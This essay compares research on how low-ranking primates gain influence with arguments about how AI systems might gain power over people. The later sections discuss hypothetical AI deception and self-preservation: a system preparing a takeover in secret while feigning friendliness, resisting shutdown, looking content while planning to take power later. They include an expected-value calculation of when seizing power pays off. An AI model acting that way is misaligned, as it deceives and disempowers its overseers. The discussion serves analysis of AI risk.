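Field tests are harder. *Exploring individual variation in associative learning abilities through an operant conditioning task* (Martina, Cowlishaw and Carter, 2020) reports an experiment meant to measure how fast 38 wild chacma baboons in Namibia would learn to avoid a bitter food by its colour. The researchers offered them two piles of maize, one red and one green, after soaking one of them in a bitter liquid. The baboons ate both, probably because a drought had left them hungry, so the experiment could not show whether high-ranking animals learn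 faster.

Even a clear correlation would not show that intelligence had raised an animal's rank. High-ranking animals may eat better, and they can work on a task without others pushing them aside. High rank can also worsen performance. Langley and colleagues describe research in which long-tailed macaques moved between groups and made fewer errors on learning tasks after falling in rank. The researchers thought defending a high position had been stressful.

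The obvious solution is to test animals before they have a rank. Langley and colleagues did this with 149 pheasant chicks, which had to learn which of two covered wells held a mealworm. They then released the birds and caught some of the males again as adults. How well a male had learned as a chick did not predict his adult rank, although his most recent rank was related to how well he learned as an adult. Only 11 of the recaptured males had grown up in the study, so it could have missed a real effect. Pheasants also do not form the kind of alliances that might reward intelligence in a primate. A similar study of young macaques or baboons that recorded their mothers' ranks and their own weights would be much more informative.

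### Monkeys that hide what they know

A monkey's performance may also depend on which other monkeys are present. *Low-status monkeys "play dumb" when learning in mixed social groups* (Drea and Wallen, 1999) describes an experiment with a colony of 55 rhesus macaques trained to split on command into high-ranking and low-ranking families. The monkeys had to learn which colours went with food. They worked on one problem with the whole colony present and another in the two separate groups, and then the researchers swapped the arrangements.

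Monkeys from high-ranking families did well in every condition. Those from low-ranking families did well only when their superiors were absent, whichever condition came first. So they had learned the colours but did not use that knowledge in front of higher-ranking monkeys. Attacks were rare during the tests, so Drea and Wallen concluded that the low-ranking monkeys were probably holding back voluntarily.

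"Playing dumb" suggests deliberate pretence, but a monkey that was merely nervous near its superiors might behave the same way. Either way, a researcher who tested only the mixed group would wrongly conclude that high-ranking families were cleverer. The experiment also shows one reason why intelligence may not benefit a low-ranking animal. An animal that finds food in front of a stronger one often loses it, as the chimpanzee Belle did to Rock.

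### What a useful skill earns

A skill is worth more to a subordinate if others need the subordinate's cooperation to benefit from it. Stammbach (1988), in *Group Responses To Specially Skilled Individuals in a Macaca Fascicularis Group*, created this situation with captive long-tailed macaques. All of them could get food from a machine with one lever. Stammbach then taught one low-ranking member of a subgroup to work a machine with three levers, which it had to pull in the right order. He repeated this with eight specialists, one after another.

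At first, high-ranking monkeys chased the specialist away from the food. Over the trials they began to hold back, and the specialist soon let them sit nearby. Some walked to the machine ahead of the specialist, as if they expected the specialist to start work. Companions also groomed the specialist more and stayed closer to it when the machine was switched off. All the predicted changes appeared in only 7 of the 55 relationships between a specialist and another monkey, and Stammbach mentions no rise in the specialists' rank in the summary of the results.

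An experiment with vervet monkeys gave the subordinate more control. *Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads*, a parrot study inspired by this work, describes how Fruteau and colleagues trained low-ranking female vervets to open containers of food. Each female refused to open hers while any higher-ranking monkey was within about 10 metres. In one group, eight monkeys had to stay back at the same time, and they learned to do so one by one, starting with the highest-ranking.

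These females had something like the veto of an irreplaceable coalition partner, because they could make the dominant monkeys wait. But they could not make them give way in a direct contest, and the dominant monkeys could still take most of the food once a container was open.

Ring-tailed lemurs may reward skill without any such bargaining. In *Knowledgeable Lemurs Become More Central in Social Networks* (2018), lemurs that solved a new task while others watched then received more friendly contact, even after the researchers removed the task. The increase didn't come from the successful lemurs approaching others more often. This looks a little like prestige, which is status that others give freely for skill or knowledge rather than yield to a threat, though being more central in the network doesn't necessarily mean having a higher rank.

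Whether others copy a skilled subordinate seems to vary. *Wild primates copy higher-ranked individuals in a social transmission experiment* reports that a new behaviour spread among wild vervets from higher-ranking monkeys to lower-ranking ones, with no sign of spread in the other direction. A clever low-ranking vervet might therefore discover something useful but have little influence on what its superiors do. By contrast, Science News' *Low-status chimps revealed as trendsetters* reports that captive chimpanzees were more likely to copy low-ranking companions than alpha males.

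### A drug that changed who became dominant

An experiment with vervets gives the clearest evidence that an animal's conduct can change its rank. *Serotonergic mechanisms promote dominance acquisition in adult male vervet monkeys* (Raleigh and colleagues, 1991) used 12 captive groups, each with three adult males, at least three adult females and their young. The researchers removed the dominant male from each group and chose one of the other two at random for treatment.

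Half the chosen males received a substance that increases the activity of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. This was either the antidepressant fluoxetine or tryptophan, which the body turns into serotonin. The other half received a drug that reduces serotonin activity. The researchers then returned the old dominant male, waited, removed him again and gave each chosen male the opposite treatment.

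The treated male became dominant in all 12 groups when his serotonin activity was increased, and his untreated companion became dominant in all 12 when it was reduced. If the drugs had no effect and each male were equally likely to win, 12 wins out of 12 would happen about once in 4,096 attempts. The same two males competed both times, so the treated males can't have won merely because they were stronger to begin with.

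The males given more serotonin became less aggressive and friendlier, particularly towards females, and then rose in rank without fighting their way up. The females may have supported them against the other male. The review *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates* attributes the rise to better social skills.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure skill. A calmer male may be easier to sit beside even if he understands his companions no better. The losses are also harder to interpret than the wins, since a drug that made a male irritable or sluggish could lower his rank without affecting his social judgement. The results do show that temperament can decide a contest between two males whose size and teeth have not changed.

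The old dominant male regained his position every time the researchers brought him back. They stopped the treatment when he returned, so nobody knows whether a treated male could have kept the position with continued doses. The experiment shows only that serotonin helps a male fill a vacancy, not that it helps him overthrow an established superior.

Rank affects serotonin too. According to the review *Neural mechanisms of social dominance*, Raleigh and colleagues had earlier found about twice as much serotonin in the blood of dominant male vervets as in that of subordinates. When the researchers isolated a dominant male, his level fell to that of a subordinate within a day, and it rose again when he rejoined the group. Without the drug experiment, we couldn't tell whether high serotonin helped males rise or only resulted from their success. Blood levels may not match what happens in the brain,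 though.

### Knowing who outranks whom

To choose allies well, an animal needs to know how others relate to each other, and experiments suggest that monkeys know this. Borgeaud, van de Waal and Bshary (2013), in *Third-Party Ranks Knowledge in Wild Vervet Monkeys (Chlorocebus aethiops pygerythrus)*, played recorded calls to wild females. Some recordings imitated a dominant female attacking a subordinate, and others imitated the reverse. Listeners looked towards the sound for longer when the roles were reversed, presumably because this surprised them.

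Grooming choices also suggest such knowledge. Mielke, Preis and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible decision-making in grooming partner choice in sooty mangabeys and chimpanzees*, recorded 1,529 occasions in Taï National Park, Ivory Coast, when an animal started to groom one of several others nearby. Both species tended to avoid a partner who had a close friend present. The friend might interrupt the grooming or draw the partner away, wasting the groomer's effort. An animal that avoids such partners for this reason must know about a friendship between two others.

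Computer models offer a simpler explanation for some of these patterns. Charlotte Hemelrijk developed DomWorld, the model that Surbeck and colleagues tested against their bonobo data. In 2012 she and Ivan Puga-Gonzalez added grooming and joint fights to a model of this type. Its simulated animals stay near the group, attack when the risk is low, groom when anxious and tend to join fights that break out close by. A win makes an animal more likely to win again. The animals do not plan, keep count of favours or know who is friends with whom.

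These rules were enough to produce all-up, bridging and all-down coalitions. The simulated animals also seemed to return support, exchange grooming for support, and use knowledge of others' ranks to choose allies. This was largely because repeated wins and losses sorted them in space, so some pairs met often, and these pairs both groomed each other and fought side by side. An observer who saw only the totals of grooming and support might conclude that the animals were trading favours.

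Real monkeys may still have knowledge that the simulated ones lack. Position does not easily explain the results of the vervet recordings, because the listener's surroundings were the same and only the roles of the two callers changed. It more easily explains the grooming result. Mielke and colleagues counted every animal in view as a possible partner and did not adjust for distance. A chimpanzee with a friend present may be sitting beside that friend, farther from the groomer, so grooming whoever is closest could produce some of the same avoidance. The researchers acknowledge that nearness may partly explain another finding, that animals often groom those close to them in rank.

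So primates seem to have some of the knowledge that skilled politics would require, but a pattern of coalitions is weak evidence that they use it. The female vervets' reactions suggest that much of the group has this knowledge, and nobody has shown that individuals who know more about their companions rank higher.

### How far ahead do groomers plan?

Accounts of chimpanzee politics often imply that males plan far ahead, grooming another male today to gain support months later. If that were so, a male should put more effort into a trusted partner, who is likely to return the favor eventually, and care less about who else is nearby.

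Kaburu and Newton-Fisher (2016), in *Bystanders, parcelling, and an absence of trust in the grooming interactions*, tested this with 774 grooming bouts among male chimpanzees at Mahale. They looked at the opening phase of each bout, when one male is grooming and the other has not yet responded. Grooming first is risky, since roughly three-quarters of the bouts ended without any grooming in return.

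According to an idea called parcelling, a male can limit such losses by grooming in short bouts. If he grooms for 150 seconds without a break and his partner walks off, he loses all that effort. If he pauses after 50 seconds and gets no response, he can stop and lose only a third as much. He should be especially careful when other males are close, because his partner could easily leave for one of them.

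The Mahale males behaved roughly as the parcelling idea predicts. The opening phase averaged about 154 seconds and was about 11 seconds shorter for each additional male within 10 metres. Groomers were also more likely to give up when more males were near. The match is imperfect because they reduced their effort by grooming fewer times, not by making each stretch shorter.

Trust made no detectable difference. Initial grooming averaged 165 seconds in pairs that groomed often and 160 seconds in pairs that groomed less. It averaged 146 seconds in pairs that usually returned each other's grooming evenly and 165 seconds in the others. In earlier research on the same males, Kaburu and Newton-Fisher had found no exchange of grooming for support in fights or for meat. The later study could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust, however, because it covered only ten males, and its comparison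 of frequent and infrequent groomers included just 44 pairs.

At Taï, the choice of grooming partner also depended on the immediate situation. Chimpanzees and mangabeys preferred the highest-ranking animal present, even if it ranked only in the middle of the whole community. They were also more likely to groom an animal they had fought with in the previous half hour, which probably helped to repair the relationship. Female chimpanzees preferred established friends, but males showed this preference weakly or not at all when starting to groom. Mielke and colleagues did not measure how long the grooming lasted, so the males may still have spent most of their grooming time on particular friends.

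These studies show chimpanzees adjusting to partners and rivals over seconds or minutes. They neither show nor rule out planning over months, because a male might be careful about each bout and still have a longer aim. Males with more strong ties tend to rise, but this need not involve planning. A male who likes certain companions and grooms them whenever it seems worthwhile could end up with reliable allies without having set out to get them.

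A good test of planning would look for grooming that makes sense only as preparation for a later contest. If a male groomed a possible supporter more in the weeks before he first challenged the alpha, and got nothing from him in the meantime, foresight would be a reasonable explanation. Researchers would have to check that the two weren't simply spending more time together, and that males who never challenged the alpha didn't show the same increase.

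## What do arguments about AI and power take from primates?

People who argue about AI risk draw two comparisons with primates and often don't distinguish between them. One is between species. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are smarter, so an AI smarter than humans might control the fate of humans. The other is between individuals in the same group. An old chimpanzee like Yeroen can't beat his rivals alone but gains influence by choosing which of them to support, so an AI with no force of its own might gain influence among people in a similar way. Either comparison could hold without the other, because humans did not come to dominate chimpanzees by winning their support.

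### Humans and chimpanzees

In the essay *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) argued that humans owe their position on Earth to their brains, not to strong muscles or sharp teeth. Brains made complex societies possible and let people accumulate technology. Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name applies this argument to AI. According to Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a summary of the book, the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and humanity's fate would come to depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way.

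Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used the example of chimpanzees to make much the same point in a 2017 reply to the AI researcher François Chollet. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* that a superintelligence could kill everyone even if it began as a mind confined to a computer.

The sixth chapter of Bostrom's book describes what such a system would need to be good at. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. In his takeover scenario, the system prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, then acts openly. The preparation resembles a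 weak animal winning support, while the takeover is more like humans overpowering chimpanzees.

The argument from chimpanzees is that intelligence gave humans control over chimpanzees, so greater intelligence would give an AI control over humans. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, finds this "suggestive, but far from airtight." Chimpanzees, for example, are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them.

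The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a similar objection in a review of Bostrom's book. He argued that brains grew far more before humans appeared than in the final step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. He asks whether an AI might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, adds that lions and leopards quite often kill chimpanzees, though chimpanzees are presumably cleverer.

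These cases suggest that intelligence brings control over other species only past some threshold, and that only humans have crossed it. There may be another threshold above us, but one crossing is too little evidence to tell. People who expect one often point to hardware. Carlsmith, citing Bostrom, notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run about two billion cycles in that time. The difference is ten-million-fold, but a chip's cycle is not a thought, so an AI would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person.

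Carlsmith gives more weight to a different weakness in the comparison, which is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people decide how to train AI systems and what to let them do. He does not assume that this control will be good enough. He uses the comparison only as background to a separate argument with six premises, including ones about the incentives to build powerful systems and the difficulty of controlling their goals. Someone who rejects the comparison entirely could still accept most of these premises. In 2021 he used the argument to estimate a chance of about 5% that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. A year later he raised the estimate to above 10%.

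### Which comparison is nearer to an AI among people?

An AI system currently depends on people for electricity, hardware and access to bank accounts or laboratories, whereas early humans did not need chimpanzees for food, shelter or permission to act. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that a person's power varies enormously depending on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them or elect them president. People may choose to give AI systems few of these advantages, and any wages a system earns will probably go to its owner.

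An AI with only its reasoning to rely on is therefore more like a weak animal inside a group than like a human facing a chimpanzee. It can get things done only if someone stronger acts for it or lets it act. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees would become more relevant if AI systems could run and defend their own power plants and factories. They might then need human cooperation about as little as a logging company needs the cooperation of chimpanzees.

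The comparison with a weak group member also has gaps. The chimpanzee Yeroen could offer a partner his muscles and teeth, while a resource-poor AI can offer only information and work. Such an AI is more like the low-ranking vervets that refused to open a food container until their superiors moved away. Unlike a chimpanzee, an AI could also copy itself, and people could retrain it or inspect its internal workings. Most importantly, the animals in a primate group differ only modestly in intelligence, so even a perfect study of which baboons reach the top would not show what happens when one member reasons far better than the rest.

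### Would a smarter system want power?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued on social media that equating intelligence with dominance is the main fallacy in the debate about existential risk from AI. He wrote that the smartest people do not dominate the rest and are not especially likely to want to. He attributes the wish to dominate to evolution in social species with hierarchies, such as chimpanzees, baboons and wolves, and says that orangutans, which he describes as clever but not social, lack it. He expects engineers to build AI systems that resemble a politician's brilliant staff, who are often smarter than their boss but don't want the boss's job.

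The animal evidence gives LeCun some support. Guinea baboons that adapted quickly to new rules did not rank higher than others, and a change in serotonin was enough to decide which of two male vervets became dominant. These findings fit the idea that ambition and temperament are separate from intelligence. But the baboon study could easily have missed a modest effect, and an animal's inherited drives are a poor guide to what a trained machine will pursue.

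Karl von Wendt, replying to LeCun, argued that an AI needs no inherited wish to dominate in order to seek power. He defines a goal as a ranking of possible future states of the world. Two agents whose rankings differ will sometimes get in each other's way, and the one with more power is more likely to get the outcome it prefers. A system built only to finish a project might resist being switched off because it couldn't finish the project afterwards. Carlsmith similarly writes that capable planners will by default have reasons to gain and keep power, whatever their objectives. Von Wendt also turns the example of the brilliant staff member against LeCun, arguing that dictators often start out in that position.

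Grace accepts that power is useful for many goals but questions whether it is worth what it takes to get it. She writes that controlling the universe might help her find romance, but that trying to take it over would be an absurd way to find it. Taking power would probably be easier for an advanced AI than for a person, but it isn't clear that it would be easy enough to be worth trying.

Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of achieving its goal if it cooperates with people. Successfully seizing power would raise that chance to 99%, but if the attempt failed, people would shut the AI down and the chance would fall to zero. Seizing power would then be worthwhile only if the attempt had at least a 91% chance of success (0.90 / 0.99). If cooperation gave the AI only a 10% chance of achieving its goal, the attempt would need only about a 10% chance of success. Von Wendt's argument is therefore strongest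 for a capable system whose goal people oppose, and weakest for one that can achieve most of its goals by doing its job.

Primates face a similar choice, and many settle for a lower rank. Low-ranking capuchins give false alarms to get a little banana, and subordinate geladas mate quietly, without challenging the animals above them. An AI with limited aims might also be content with a subordinate position. But von Wendt warns that a system planning to take power later would have good reason to look equally content, because people hand over more decisions to a system they find useful.

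### Individual minds or shared knowledge?

Another objection is that human power never came from the intelligence of a single mind. Grace asks readers to imagine Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an ordinary American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from what earlier people discovered and passed on, and from banks, trade and the internet, which help many people work together. Carlsmith notes that a single human with no education or help would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

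Grace thinks cleverness makes surprisingly little difference even among people who share the same technology. She cites a rough estimate that someone with an IQ of 130 earns $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She concludes that we should not expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to match the achievements of a whole society.

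In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding also doubts that a better brain in one machine would suddenly make it as superior to humans as humans are to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees do better than people on some tests of working memory, but they have no symbolic language and do not keep improving on their ancestors' tools. Vinding calls these "zero-to-one" differences. People went from no physics to enough physics to predict the motion of the planets, and an AI can improve on that knowledge but can't repeat the step from having none. Much of humans' advantage over chimpanzees also came long after modern human brains appeared, as people developed writing, mathematics and science.

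The obvious reply is that AI systems can share knowledge and cooperate too, perhaps better than people can. Grace herself expects them to be better at extracting information from humanity's records and at coordinating with each other. A person takes decades to train, and much of their expertise is lost when they die, while a developer can copy a trained system in minutes. Even if von Neumann could not have replaced a hundred thousand people, a hundred thousand copies of him might have come much closer. Grace's argument is therefore stronger against one clever machine than against many working together.

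Vinding's point about unrepeatable steps is harder to answer, but it may matter less for power than for understanding. A society with better weapons can conquer another even when both have language and cumulative technology. A commenter on the forum post asks readers to imagine waking for only one day a month while everyone else carries on as normal. After 12 of your days, a year of new developments has passed. You could understand any one of them if someone explained it, but you would struggle to influence events. If AI systems worked 30 times as fast as people, people could be in that position even though both had language and science.

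Vinding also rejects intelligence scales that put chimpanzees at 60, the average person at 98 and Einstein at 100, with future AI far above them all. His counterexample is chess, where a beginner has an Elo rating of about 300, the highest rating any human has achieved is 2,882, and perfect play would rate about 3,600 according to estimates he cites. The gap between a beginner and the best human player is more than three times the gap between that player and perfect play.

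But a small gap on the scale can still decide nearly every game. The usual chess formula gives the best human an expected score of about 1.6% against the perfect player, who is rated 718 points higher. One endorsement of Yudkowsky and Soares's book likens a conflict with superintelligent AI to chess for this reason, predicting that the AI would win as easily as today's chess programs beat the best human players.

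Chess gives both players the same pieces, but a resource-poor AI would start with almost none. A stronger player can win with fewer pieces if the gap in skill is large enough, and nobody knows how large that gap would be in politics or war. Also, both sides can lose in many human conflicts. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and the one who swerves loses face. Suppose a driver who swerves alone loses 1 point, and each driver loses 10 in a crash. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other, however clever, does best to swerve and lose 1 point. A government might hold off a smarter machine in the same way by making an automatic shutdown hard to cancel, though the machine could commit itself first.

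Grace also objects that corporations already pursue goals and have abilities far beyond any individual's, yet people generally keep them under some control. If superhuman ability and imperfect goals were enough for disaster, corporations should have caused one. Carlsmith answers that a corporation consists of people, so human abilities limit it and human values guide it. An organisation made up entirely of AI systems would lack both restraints. The number of people a powerful system still depends on may therefore matter more than its intelligence.

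### Deferring to people who know more

Primates mostly gain rank through threats, support in fights or inherited position. People can also gain prestige, when others freely defer to them in order to learn from them. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) contrasts prestige with dominance, which it limits to deference obtained by force or threats. Research on animals uses the word "dominance" more broadly.

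In their theory, natural selection favoured people who copied the most successful members of their group. Learning a skill such as hunting requires time with a good hunter, so learners offered flattery and favours in return for staying close. Newcomers could then copy whoever received the most attention, without judging everyone's skill themselves. An AI that gave reliable advice might gain influence in the same way, without threatening anyone.

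According to *By Reverence, Not Fear* (2019), evidence for prestige in other species is "virtually non-existent". The lemurs that received more friendly contact after solving a task may be a partial exception. Arguments about whether people would defer to an expert machine therefore have to rely mainly on research on people.

Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, measured how strongly people favour those whom others already follow. They recruited 800 people online and put them in groups of ten. In each round, participants saw 80 blue and yellow dots for one second and judged which colour was more common. The split was always 42 to 38, and people were right about 65% of the time. After ten rounds alone, they played 40 more, making their own judgement each time and then having to choose a group member to copy.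 They could see how often the others had copied each member and how accurate each had recently been. Correct answers earned them a small bonus.

Participants strongly favoured members whom others had copied often. In the statistical model, a person's pull grows with the number of times others have copied them, raised to the power *s*. If *s* is 1, someone who has been copied twice as often has twice the pull. Morgan and colleagues estimated *s* at 2.76, which means someone copied twice as often has nearly seven times the pull (2^2.76 ≈ 6.8). Since each new follower adds to the count, an early lead can grow quickly. The Gini coefficient of prestige, which is 0 if everyone has equal prestige and 1 if one person has it all, averaged 0.47.

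People relied less on popularity when they had better evidence of skill. When they saw each member's accuracy over the last ten rounds, they gave prestige 0.4 times as much weight as accuracy. When they saw only the last round, they gave prestige more than three times as much weight as accuracy. In those groups, the link between skill and prestige was weak, and several low-skill participants gained a large following. People might similarly trust a popular AI system when they can't easily check its answers, whether or not it deserves their trust.

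The experiment probably exaggerates how readily people defer, because participants had to copy someone and nothing important depended on the choice. Morgan and colleagues also left out threats, friendship and most other influences on real groups. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* (2019) found that people's standing in real groups was unrelated to how much they knew about the task. Morgan and colleagues cite research in which prestige was associated with influence and likeability but not necessarily with ability. An AI might therefore gain more influence by being liked than by being right.

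Prestige can also turn into the power to coerce. *Dominance in humans* (Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, 2022) explains that a prestigious person often becomes the leader of a coalition, which can then punish disloyal followers and outsiders. In larger societies, prestige can bring wealth or public office, both of which give a person control over others. A person can gain this power without becoming physically stronger, much as a weak chimpanzee can become dangerous once others fight on his side.

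People can still gain power through coercion without having prestige, though Zeng and colleagues consider this route relatively precarious. From about the age of two, children form hierarchies based partly on aggression. Adults usually dislike domineering people and are reluctant to choose them as leaders, but *Rebels with a cause?* (2023) notes that this reluctance weakens during economic uncertainty or competition between groups. A country that feared losing to a rival might likewise accept an AI system or AI company that it would otherwise think too powerful.

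### When followers unite against a leader

In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that nomadic hunter-gatherers stay equal because the rest of the group unites to hold down ambitious individuals. He calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which "the weak combine forces to actively dominate the strong." It resembles a permanent all-up coalition that includes almost everyone. Boehm stresses that the group must keep up the pressure because ambitious people continue to appear.

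The pressure usually starts with criticism or ridicule and can escalate to disobedience, expulsion or killing. *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, Barclay and colleagues, 1993) collects cases from many small societies. !Kung communities in southern Africa have executed extremely aggressive men. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, one man can kill another by stealth, so even a strong bully is at risk. The Yaruro of South America killed a chief who had made his own deals with outsiders.

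Chimpanzees sometimes gang up on an alpha, but people can do so more easily. Zeng and colleagues point out that language lets weaker people plan together while the target is absent, and that spears and poisoned arrows make attacking him less dangerous. Four male chimpanzees killed Pimu after a fight happened to break out, whereas a group of people could have agreed on the killing weeks earlier.

People also restrain those who are merely very good at something. The Ju/'hoansi, a !Kung people, insult the meat that a successful hunter brings home, and Aché hunters in Paraguay leave their kills outside camp for others to find. Morgan and colleagues cite these customs as ways to keep skilled hunters from gaining too much status. People could similarly restrain an AI they admired for its expertise, long before it threatened anyone.

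One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* predicted that if an AI bought up a large share of the world's wealth by trading, people would close the stock markets before they tolerated so much power in one trader. The AI might be far better at trading than everyone else combined, but its winnings would be worth little if people stopped honouring the trades.

Reverse dominance has often failed, however. Boehm believes that nearly all humans lived as equals until about 12,000 years ago, but over the past 5,000 years chiefs, kings and states have come to rule most of them. Other anthropologists doubt that early foragers were so equal. Morgan and colleagues mention archaeological signs of slavery and elaborate burials on the Pacific Northwest coast of North America. Even if Boehm is right about small bands, their members knew each other and could watch an ambitious hunter every day, whereas people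 in a large society may not notice that an AI system is gaining power until many of them already depend on it.

The ambitious person may also have defenders. Boehm and colleagues note that killing an aggressive man is risky in societies with blood feuds because his clan may take revenge, but his own clan can kill him without starting a feud. Similarly, a company that profits from an AI system might protect it from outsiders, and would also be best placed to shut it down.

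## How could an AI with no resources of its own gain influence?

An AI with nothing but its reasoning has to work through others, as a physically weak primate does. Researchers have tested whether AI systems can gain influence in several of the ways primates do, mostly in experiments with paid participants or in games with other AI systems. The results are good evidence of what AI systems can get others to do, but because a person set the system's goal in nearly all of these tests, they are weak evidence that a system would seek influence for itself.

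### Advising rivals

Yeroen, the old male at Arnhem, had influence because two stronger males each needed him against the other, and he could refuse to help either. The nearest AI counterpart is an adviser to competing companies, politicians or states. Suppose two firms have strengths of 4 and 3, and an AI system's advice adds 2 to whichever firm receives it. With that advice, the weaker firm wins by 5 to 4. The system then seems to be in the same position as the weakest of three chimpanzees with strengths of 4, 3 and 2.

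But a chimpanzee can fight on only one side at a time, while a company can sell the same AI to both. If both firms take the advice, the stronger one leads again, by 6 to 5. Neither firm can safely give the advice up, though. If each firm's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, the stronger firm's chance falls from 55% to 44% if it alone stops using the system, and the weaker firm's falls from 45% to 33% if it alone stops. If both stopped, their chances would be 57% and 43%, almost the same as when both use it. A widely sold system may therefore keep its position mainly because each rival fears falling behind.

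Organisations already use AI in contests with rivals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use it to hold text conversations with voters. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems have become centres of power in their own right, and that policymakers should treat them as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Its examples include systems that screen job applicants, decide on loans and trade shares with little human involvement.

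Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues stress that they are describing what these systems do, not claiming that the systems are persons. But none of their examples shows a system bargaining between rivals. A bank that lets an AI decide on loans can replace that AI with another, so the bank keeps much of the power.

The company that supplies the AI may also gain more than the AI does. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides of a contest use the same systems, the supplier could tilt the result by deciding which positions its models will argue for. The supplier would then be in Yeroen's position, and the AI would be its tool. The AI itself would gain only in a scenario that is still conjecture, where it favours one client without its owner's approval and gets something in return, such as wider access to the client's accounts.

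### Users who defend a model

Male chimpanzees with strong bonds tend to rise in rank, probably because their friends support them in conflicts. People who grow attached to an AI system might similarly defend it against its owner. The clearest case so far is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and kept as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the change. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my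 dead friend." Another called GPT-4o a creative partner in their business.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, so we can't tell from them how common such feelings were among all users. Lai also found that complaints about users' rights were more common in posts where people described the change as forced. Some people may have been defending their freedom to choose a model more than GPT-4o itself.

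The users' success did not last. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, which is probably one reason the share was low. Users protested again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

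In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. The campaign lasted for months, but its members did not control the computers that ran GPT-4o and could not keep it available, just as Luit's many female allies at Arnhem could not keep him in power. OpenAI could also intervene while GPT-4o was still available. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which one the user had chosen.

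Neither Lai nor Wu presents evidence that GPT-4o organised the campaign. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement. Training that rewards warmth could therefore win a model defenders even if the model doesn't organise them or aim to survive. The protests also had some effect on later models. OpenAI said the feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality, so parts of GPT-4o's style may have outlasted the model.

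A randomised trial shows that an AI's manner can cause attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting different amounts of a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

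People who used the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and felt better understood, by 10 points. They relied on the AI only slightly more, by less than 3 points. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, while very warm ones put some people off. Warm versions also became less appealing with use, and their lead over cold ones in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points at the start to 4 by the twentieth session. Four weeks of conversation brought no detectable benefit to users' psychological or social health.

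An extra 6 points of sadness is a much weaker reaction than campaigning to save a model. But attachment can matter even if it's rare, because a small fraction of a large service's users can be thousands of people. A third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. A developer can also weaken these bonds. Kirk and colleagues adjusted the AI's warmth by changing a single number, while Yeroen's rivals had no such control over him.

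### Relying on AI advice

The low-ranking vervets that could open food containers made higher-ranking monkeys wait because no other monkey in their group could open them. People also give prestige to those who know more. An AI might gain either kind of influence by giving advice that people can't easily get elsewhere.

In the United States, few people so far rely on AI to choose a candidate. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that, in a poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or issue on the ballot. Only 12% had used or planned to use it to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for.

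Even 10% could matter in a close race. If one in ten of those voters switched from one major candidate to the other because of AI advice, that would be 1% of all voters, and the margin would change by 2 percentage points. The poll does not show that this happened. Some people who ask an AI about candidates will ignore the answer, and advice from different systems may favor different candidates.

Americans also say they give AI little authority. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,036 adults and found that only 9% were very likely to consider information factual because an AI had verified it, slightly fewer than the 11% who were very likely to do so because most people thought it was true.

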